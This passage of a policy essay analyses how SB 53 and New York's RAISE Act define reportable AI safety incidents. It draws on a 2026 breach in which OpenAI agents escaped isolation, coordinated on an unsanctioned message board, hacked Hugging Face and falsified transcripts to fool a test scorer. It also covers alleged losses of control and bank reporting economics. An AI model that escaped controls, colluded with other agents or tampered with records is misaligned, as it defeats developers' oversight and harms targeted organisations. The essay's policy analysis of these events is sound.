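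A company that volunteers information can also decide how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An SB 53 report might not have covered these questions either. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, and that investigation may cover them.

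Nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves, and this is the largest difficulty. KQED warned in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean they had no similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within weeks, and Google has since acknowledged one too, though Google's may have happened after KQED's warning. The public list is therefore a minimum, and it probably over-represents cases that a victim or a journalist was likely to uncover.

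Federal officials have not been satisfied with letting companies decide when to disclose incidents. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that takes nearly the opposite approach to a harm-based criterion. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

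Companies sometimes disclose more voluntarily than a short statutory report would contain, but that doesn't show they will disclose incidents promptly, or at all when nobody else is likely to find out.

### How the legislature narrowed the definition

The version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have covered more of these events than the one Newsom signed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out that earlier text in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

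| | July 2025 text | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a risk to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury |
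| Deception | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The catastrophe provision became broader in one respect, because the victim threshold fell from 100 to 50, but narrower in two others. The July text counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it included models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. The signed version requires a single incident, and it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, unless another listed route applies.

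The San Francisco Public Press traced the change to the weight-theft part of the definition to amendments made on 5 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. The Appropriations Committee had already passed a weaker version of the bill on 29 August. A spokesperson for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry group. Wiener's office said it could not answer questions about who had made individual edits or why.

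Critics objected most strongly to the new requirement that the theft of model weights cause injury before it is reportable. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag for authorities", because it could lead to someone building a bioweapon or could signal a loss of control.

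Their objection is persuasive even though the threshold is only one injury. Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer can't watch what the stolen copy does. Before the theft became reportable, somebody would have to be hurt, and the developer would have to find out that the stolen copy was responsible. The theft itself is much easier to identify, and it happens while officials may still be able to prevent harm.

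However, restoring the July wording on weight theft would not have brought the Hugging Face breach into the law. That limb covers people who break into a model, but the intruders in July 2026 were models, and their target was a company. The change to the loss-of-control limb mattered more. Hugging Face had to investigate and respond to the intrusion, so under the July wording of that limb, a lawyer could have argued that the company had suffered damage to its money or property. That wording would probably not have covered the visa applications, because officials processed none of them and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

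Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. But in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, he also told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, and described it as a bill the governor would sign.

### The case for a high bar

Supporters of a high threshold can reasonably argue on political grounds that a narrow reporting duty may be worth more than a broad one that a governor vetoes. Newsom had vetoed the broader bill of 2024. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8 after the September amendments, and Anthropic supported it. New York's law also supports this argument, since the state gave up its more risk-based wording to match California's.

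This does not show that every amendment was necessary. The September changes arrived together, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the bill would have failed with the original weight-theft provision. Politics can also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed.

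A high threshold also spares companies from making difficult judgments under threat of a fine. In a September 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included the letter in its analysis. The groups wanted a flexible timeline for investigations and at least 60 days to correct a violation. Requiring an injury addresses part of their complaint, because it is usually easier to establish whether somebody has been hurt than whether a risk has increased.

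Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues more broadly for restraint. It praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for basing rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. It also warns that required filings could become a formality, citing the requirement that large developers summarise their internal risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed. If many filings are routine, the office that reads them may miss an important one.

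Companies would have to sort through a lot of material. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test logs. If the law required a report whenever a test produced something odd, the Office could receive many trivial reports.

But the threshold could be lowered without going that far. The incidents described here come to only about 20, even counting each victim separately, and some of them may overlap. If companies had reported all of them, the Office would have received fewer than two reports a month. There may be many more that nobody has disclosed, but a large number of hidden break-ins would be a strong reason to collect reports. The danger of false alarms is therefore a better argument against vague wording than against a clear requirement, such as one to report when a model breaks into another organisation's computers.

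The Office's view that not every cyber incident belongs in the system is also sensible up to a point. Victims can already go to the police, and California has other channels for ordinary cyberattacks. The Office also has sources of information besides the incident clause. It was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents even though it said no report was due, and large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

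However, Snow's own testimony makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary cyber incident. Snow told legislators that these cases differed from the threats the Office usually briefed them on, because there was no attacker and no human had directed the intrusions. A system for tracking dangerous behaviour by AI models would seem the natural place for them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), supports SB 53's general approach of gathering evidence to guide later policy, but says California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

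### What the first annual summary can reveal

No official count of incident reports appears to be public. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the Office had received any reports through its portal. Snow gave no number, but said that the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). As of August 2026, neither the register nor the Office's own list, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature*, showed a filing.

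The summary will cover critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed. It could leave out the Hugging Face breach and every other incident in the table, because companies disclosed them outside the reporting system and officials may decide that none of them qualified.

A count of zero would also be weak evidence that reportable incidents are rare. If these incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ, which is about 5% when λ is three. One year without an incident therefore rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence. If companies discover and report just half of the incidents, a year without a report rules out only rates above about six a year.

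Any number above zero would be more informative, since it would be evidence that the duty had produced something beyond what companies chose to announce. But the Office must anonymize and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies large enough for the act's heavier duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few candidates, even a brief description of a single incident could identify the developer, so the Office may have to publish little more than the count.

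## Unclear conditions and narrow readings by the reporting company

When a developer finds an event that SB 53 might cover, the developer itself decides whether the event was a critical safety incident. If it decides the event was not, it files no report, and the Office of Emergency Services does not learn about the event or the decision.

Strategic narrowing means choosing a defensible way to interpret, classify or investigate an event in order to place it outside the definition and avoid reporting it. A company in honest doubt adopts the reading it thinks a court would adopt, and would do the same if reporting had no drawbacks. Concealment means hiding or falsifying the facts of an event that the company believes the law covers, whereas strategic narrowing need not involve lying.

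Outsiders can rarely see why a company classified an event as it did, but they can sometimes check whether its accounts of the event agree. If a company tells customers that an event was a turning point for security but records it internally as a minor test failure, the internal classification was probably not its honest view.

### How a company can narrow a definition

The simplest way for a company to avoid reporting an incident is to read a vague term narrowly. Luskin (2025) warns in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that companies look for qualifying phrases in legislation and interpret them to narrow the law's scope. "Loss of control" in SB 53 could mean that a model acted outside its limits for a few hours, or that nobody was able to stop it. A developer that could have switched off its servers at any time would prefer the second reading.

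Sometimes the company itself wrote the vague wording it has to interpret. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's own safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the allegation and described the framework's language as ambiguous. The ambiguity may have been unintentional, but a company has a lot of discretion when it writes a text, interprets it and judges its own compliance.

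A company can also give the event a different label. The label has no legal force, because SB 53's definition depends on what happened, but it can determine who reviews the event. A "security incident" goes to a security team, which may ask about stolen data but not about deception, and a "failed test run" may go to nobody. The Hugging Face breach could carry several labels. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report concluded that it was a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developer intended) as much as a failure of security. The Office of Emergency Services referred to a "cybersecurity incident" in its reply to Mission Local, and someone who starts from that label may never consider the deception limb of the definition.

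Splitting one event into several can keep each part below a threshold. SB 53 counts catastrophic harm from "a single incident" but does not define where one incident ends. If the same group of agents carried out three attacks that each caused $400 million in damage, the damage would pass the $1 billion threshold only if the attacks counted as one incident. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times.

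The boundaries of the Hugging Face breach are just as unclear. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the underlying behaviour to more than two months before the breach. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the dates with SB 53 in mind, and the dates limited an outside study, not a legal filing. Still, a report covering only that week would make the danger seem much smaller than a report covering the whole period.

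A company may also stop investigating before it establishes a reportable fact. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that fixes the flaw and ends its investigation before anyone reads the logs may never discover that its model deceived it. Stopping early is less useful under New York's and Illinois's "reasonable belief" wording, because facts the company already has can start the deadline. California also doesn't require companies to update their reports; under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report.

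Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company stopped looking or failed to notice. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the breach. Ignoring the signs would be much closer to strategic narrowing than missing them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not the incident reporting clause.

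A company can avoid reportable findings by not testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly. SB 53's quarterly summaries have this weakness. The act, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires large developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. But its published framework may commit it to making one, and developers also need tests to find out what their products can do.

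The deception limb exempts deception that appears in an evaluation designed to bring it out, but not deception that staff find while monitoring a model's ordinary work. A company that wanted to report less would therefore have more reason to avoid close monitoring than planned deception tests.

### Uber's bug-bounty payment

Uber relabelled a 2016 data breach as security research. Two hackers copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug-bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the people affected or the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating its security after an earlier breach. New management disclosed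 the breach in November 2017.

In 2022, a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the breach, of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in 2025 and upheld the conviction.

Uber went beyond strategic narrowing, because the agreements contained a false statement. The definition also left little room for doubt, since state breach laws specifically list driver's licence numbers. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by the states and the District of Columbia. A developer that called a model's deception a "failed test run" might not have to falsify anything, because that could be a fair description.

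People outside Uber also had evidence. The hackers knew what they had taken, and a federal agency was already asking questions. By contrast, a model's deception may leave traces only in its developer's logs. The Uber case is therefore good evidence that companies relabel events to avoid disclosure, but it gives little reason to expect that a court would catch a company doing so under SB 53.

### The deception limb and the Hugging Face breach

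In July 2026, when few details were public, Arnold and Llerena assessed the Hugging Face breach against the deception limb's three conditions. They thought it might meet one or more, but doubted that it met all three.

The Office's Jonathan Snow testified on 10 August that no report was due. Much more evidence came out on 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on what they had found at OpenAI.

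One condition is that a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could point to models that bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information as possible evidence of this. But they noted that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on an agent's intentions. The models might have just used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did.

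The August investigation found that agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the test's automated scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, so they worked on falsifying them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in tampering.

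OpenAI could still argue for a narrow reading. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. A lawyer could say that the agents deceived a test rather than their developer, or that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The description of the message board also matters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls it "secret", which suggests deception, while Wijk and colleagues call it "unsanctioned", which suggests only disobedience.

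The broader reading seems better. A falsified transcript misleads anyone at OpenAI who relies on it, whichever reader the agent had in mind. The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, but the act refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques and does not require them to succeed.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The breach began during a test, and KQED concluded that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly. As far as they knew, nobody had designed the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. KQED's reading would exempt nearly anything a model did during a safety test. The August findings slightly strengthen Arnold and Llerena's case, because OpenAI had set impossible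 tasks, which can provoke cheating, but had done so unintentionally.

A company could exploit this condition by stating in every test plan that the evaluation also looks for deception, then claiming the exemption for whatever happened.

Arnold and Llerena considered a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more severe, but so do most improvements in AI. The harm from the breach itself was also far from catastrophic.

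The later evidence makes the danger look greater. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the capabilities shown "represent a critical shift in the security landscape". One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

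But these statements mostly concern the hacking and the cooperation between agents. Under the statute, the manner of the deception must demonstrate the increased risk, and the successful log tampering was small. The best answer is that the deception and the cooperation were parts of the same effort, which hundreds of agents pursued for days in an environment OpenAI was supposed to control. The act lists evading a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe. A court could accept this argument or decide that a warning about future models does not demonstrate a material increase in risk now.

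The August findings make deception much easier to establish, but the risk condition still leaves it uncertain whether the breach had to be reported. The findings also mean that Snow's testimony should not decide the matter, because California's 15 days run from discovery. If OpenAI learned facts in August that brought the breach within the definition, it would have had to report then.

### How several conditions reduce coverage

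When a law requires an event to meet three conditions, the event may be unlikely to meet all of them even if it probably meets each one. Suppose a company's lawyers think a court would have a 60% chance of finding any one of the deception limb's three conditions met. If the three rulings are independent, the chance that the court would find all three met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

| Chance for each condition | One condition | Two conditions | Three conditions | Four conditions |
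|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

A company with a cut-off of one third, like the earlier one that faced a $1 million penalty and a $100,000 cost of reporting, would not report if the chance that all the conditions were met was 22%. With three equally likely conditions, each would need about a 69% chance of being met before the company reported.

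By the same arithmetic, the August findings may not have been enough. If they raised the chance that the deception condition was met from 60% to 90% and the other chances stayed the same, the combined chance would rise only to about 32%, just below the cut-off. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how a court would rule on the breach.

The conditions are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, evidence that a model skilfully falsified logs could persuade a court that the model was both deceptive and dangerous. If three conditions each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 60% if they always held or failed together, and zero if at least one failed in every case.

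The company has to multiply the probabilities because it is predicting three separate rulings, and if it wants to avoid reporting, it needs to win only one of the three arguments. A court in a civil case doesn't normally multiply them. It decides whether each required fact is more likely than not, so three facts that are each 60% likely to be true could be enough.

### Deciding before the facts are known

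Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires companies to classify an event using facts that the report is supposed to bring out. A company may need to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the model had and how much work it took to regain control before it can say whether the model deceived its developer or posed a greater danger to the public.

The Hugging Face breach supports their objection. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while the company's own investigation was still under way. The investigators' findings on altered logs appeared almost six weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI's refusal to classify the event before it finished investigating was reasonable under the statute, but the refusal delayed the decision to report until a report had lost much of its value.

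One can reply that the law needs to filter out trivial reports. Conditions such as deception and catastrophic risk direct attention to the most important events, and a developer is better placed than the state to recognise them.

This reply justifies a filter, but not one that depends on the conclusions of an investigation. Staff can often establish that a model left its sandbox long before they can explain why. The number of such events may also be manageable. Even if all 80 or so losses of control alleged in the Attorney General's complaint had happened in a single year, OpenAI would have filed fewer than two reports a week.

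Arnold and Llerena's alternative also has this problem. They would collect information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in high-risk fields or that demonstrates a failure of safety or security. A company could interpret "unexpected" narrowly to avoid reporting, by saying that it had foreseen the event. The Attorney General's complaint could have supported that argument, because it calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A failure of security would be easier to establish, and the breach plainly involved one.

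### What employees can safely report

An employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company has read the law too narrowly, but the definitions that determine what the company must report also limit the employee's protection. LawAI explains that California protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53. If the definitions do not cover an event, however, the company breaks no reporting duty by staying silent, and employees cannot report that silence as a violation.

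The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, a standard that LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. But it is unclear how that standard would apply to an event with perhaps a 22% chance of meeting the definition. An OpenAI employee reporting the company's silence about Hugging Face would also have to explain why a senior state official was mistaken. The August findings might give the employee reasonable cause, if they could argue that all three conditions were met.

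The act separately protects people who report a catastrophic danger, whether or not there has been a violation. Luskin's criticism that the incident definition sets too high a bar for whistleblowers partly overlooks this protection, because for these reports the definition determines who is protected rather than what they may disclose. Luskin also omits the definition's deception clause, which appears in the whistleblower chapter reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

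The definition of catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a human directed, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person. An employee who notices a warning sign will seldom be able to estimate casualties, whether the threshold is 50 deaths or the 100 in an early draft of SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which commented on that draft, observed that something catastrophic may at first "just 'look odd'".

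Employees may not know whether their job is close enough to the risk of critical safety incidents to give them this extra protection. LawAI thinks the wording could cover only members of a safety team, or anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be such an incident. A software engineer who finds altered logs by accident might not be covered.

Raising the concern inside the company carries a risk too. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who uses the channel properly could therefore be identified and have no protection under the act. Where the protection does apply, the state can fine the developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although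 the employee can also sue.

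## Risk-based wording and defensive over-reporting

New York's legislators first tried a definition that did not wait for anyone to get hurt. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 required developers to report certain events that revealed a danger. The text, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of "critical harm" or an event that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". To meet the risk-based part, the event also had to be one of four kinds:

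- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- the theft, accidental release, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

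A large developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, the period started when the developer learned of the incident or of facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

This wording would probably have covered the theft of a model's weights before anybody misused them. It would also have made the Hugging Face breach much harder to leave unreported, because OpenAI's models did something nobody had asked for and the controls around them failed. The company could then have argued only that the breach was no evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

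### Support, objections and the rewritten act

Safety advocates liked the clause because it did not require an injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that New York's bill had closed a loophole on stolen model weights that California's bill left open. Bill Richling, a spokesperson for the bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said the definition "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm".

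In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved on the grounds that a disclosure would take about two sentences and that the bill seemed carefully written to avoid burdening companies.

Business groups complained that California's 15-day deadline might be too short to establish the facts, and this complaint applies even more strongly to a 72-hour limit. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay on California's bill, calls "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" vague standards that would help employees bring weak whistleblower claims. The essay isn't about incident reports, but "increased risk" is at least as vague as either phrase.

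The New York State Senate bill *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The new article, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), uses California's definition. Willkie (2025), a law firm's summary of the bill as passed, lists the original penalties.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
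| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Model acting on its own | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Failed controls or unauthorized use | Reportable if they show an increased risk | No separate category |
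| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger remain, but they now matter less because, under most of the definition, a developer must report only when it has reason to believe that someone has already been harmed.

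Legislators made the change to match California's law, so the change is not evidence that the original wording would have produced too many reports. Experience cannot settle the question either, because the risk-based definition was law for about a week at most. Counsel Stack's copy of the original text lists an effective date of 19 March 2026, and Governor Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March.

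### The argument that vague wording floods the regulator

The case against a clause like New York's original one has four premises.

1. Companies often cannot tell whether a vague definition covers an event.
2. The law punishes silence about a covered event more heavily than a needless report.
3. A short deadline makes a company decide before it has investigated.
4. The authority cannot separate the serious reports from the rest.

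If companies were unsure whether an incident had to be reported, faced heavier penalties for failing to report than for reporting unnecessarily, and had a short deadline, they would file doubtful cases, which is defensive reporting. The extra filings would do much damage only if the authority also had no good way to sort them.

The original wording was unclear because it set no minimum for "increased", whereas the deception limb that replaced it requires a "materially increased" risk. Under a literal reading, a theft of weights that made a catastrophe very slightly more likely would have counted. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, reads "demonstrable evidence" as making the threshold for a report higher. It does in one respect, since a company could have ignored a vague worry that had no evidence behind it. But the phrase concerns the quality of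 the evidence, and a company can have excellent evidence of a tiny increase in risk.

The penalties were also lopsided. The act prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements, but it set no fine for honestly reporting an event that turned out not to qualify. As in the earlier example, a $10 million maximum penalty can make it worth reporting even events that the law very probably does not cover, if reports cost little to file.

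It is less clear whether such fines would frighten a frontier developer. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $10 million fine is 2% of revenue and a $1 million fine is 0.2%. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five companies covered by California's law at nearly $5.7 trillion. Tsalidis thinks that even a low fine has an effect, because technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without one. A low fine may be enough to make a company report an event that clearly qualifies, but it is a weak reason to report a doubtful one, especially if the report could damage the company's reputation.

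Over-reporting can also increase a company's risk in lawsuits. *More on SB 53* warns that written summaries of internal whistleblower complaints would be a "discovery goldmine" for plaintiffs' lawyers. Incident reports could be just as useful to those lawyers if they obtained them, and a company that files many doubtful reports creates more of them.

The deadline puts less pressure on companies than its length suggests. Seventy-two hours is very little time to investigate an AI agent's behaviour, but the period starts only once a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A company with one odd log entry and no such belief can keep investigating. A company that does have that belief can file a short first report and, under the amended act, send a fuller one later (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026). The deadline therefore pushes companies to file early mostly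 about events that a regulator would probably want to hear about.

When the argument is applied to frontier AI, its weakest premise is that the authority could not sort the reports. If five companies each filed a doubtful report every week, New York would receive 260 a year. One official could read them all and phone the companies when a report was unclear, which would happen often because the required disclosure is so short.

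### How banks "cry wolf"

Banks have worked under a vague reporting duty for decades. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of crimes such as money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal economic model of this system. The final version appeared in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011.

Takáts explains that the government left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose, because criminals can't plan around a standard that isn't spelled out. Banks also have to report every cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals get round that rule by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones.

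The model follows a single transfer of money.

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, of whether the transfer is money laundering. The signal is usually right but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to report. It cannot convey everything it knows in a short form, so the government learns only whether a report exists.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it can try harder when there is a report.
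4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right nine times out of ten. A bank that reports only the transfers with a high signal files 180 reports, of which 90 are correct. The 820 transfers it doesn't report include 10 cases of laundering. A report is therefore very informative, because it raises the chance that a transfer is laundering from 10% to 50%.

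Suppose also that the government uncovers the truth about half of the reported transfers. Takáts's equations then imply that it uncovers the truth about only 1 in 82 unreported transfers, because it concentrates on the cases most likely to be criminal. It catches about 45 of the 100 launderers.

The bank still runs a small risk on each low-signal transfer that it does not report. It faces the same comparison as an AI developer, d × q × F > C, except that q is now the chance that the transfer is laundering. Here q and d (the chance that the government finds out) are both 1 in 82. If a report costs $100, the bank should report even its least suspicious transfers once the fine exceeds $100 × 82 × 82, or about $672,000.

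Above that fine, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The government then learns nothing from the reports, because each reported transfer has the same 10% chance of being laundering. It has to spread its effort evenly, and under the same equations it catches about 10 launderers instead of 45. Takáts calls this result "crying wolf".

A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 a transfer, a fine below about $62,000 will not sustain careful monitoring. With a very small fine, the bank stops monitoring and the government again catches about 10. As the fine rises from zero, prosecutions increase and then fall back to their starting level.

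Takáts concludes that the fine for failing to report should be lower when money laundering does more harm, because the government will already be investigating harder, which makes silence riskier for the bank. A legislature that responds to a frightening event by raising both enforcement and fines can end up with less useful information.

Takáts suggests three remedies: lower fines, a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider that each additional report makes the others less informative. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would not be poorer on average.

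### The American evidence

Takáts compares the model with what happened in the United States after suspicious activity reports began in 1996. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, began fining institutions for neglecting to file them. Its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004.

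Reports filed by banks and similar institutions also increased, by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000 and 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned of defensive filing because it feared that institutions were coming to believe they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

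This pattern fits the model, but it is weak evidence that the additional reports caused the decline. The data cover only a few years, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they exclude reports that helped convict someone of a more serious crime. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and assumes that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same.

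Some of the growth in reports had causes other than fear. Mondaq's *Suspicious Activity Reports Ten Most Common Errors* gives totals of 204,915 reports in 2001 and 1,078,894 in 2006, and attributes part of the increase to lower filing thresholds. Businesses such as money transmitters also joined the reporting system in those years. Filings by banks and similar institutions rose much less, from 203,538 to 567,080.

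Better data from Italy, however, suggest that stricter enforcement can bring in useful reports as well as defensive ones. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' filings before and after on-site inspections with those of other banks. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that stricter enforcement will bring in useful reports while fines are still moderate, but it means that a rise in filings doesn't prove that banks are crying wolf.

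### Filing volumes now, and attempts to reduce them

The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the United States has kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also reports growth, of 8% in a year, but gives a lower total for calendar 2025, 4.105 million, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million. The different year-ends can't explain a gap this large, so the two counts probably include different filings.

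Very few of these reports concern anyone the FBI is investigating. FinCEN lists about 20,000 reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's filings, that named subjects of five FBI programmes, including those on complex financial crime and international terrorism. But other agencies also use the reports, and a report can become useful years after a bank files it.

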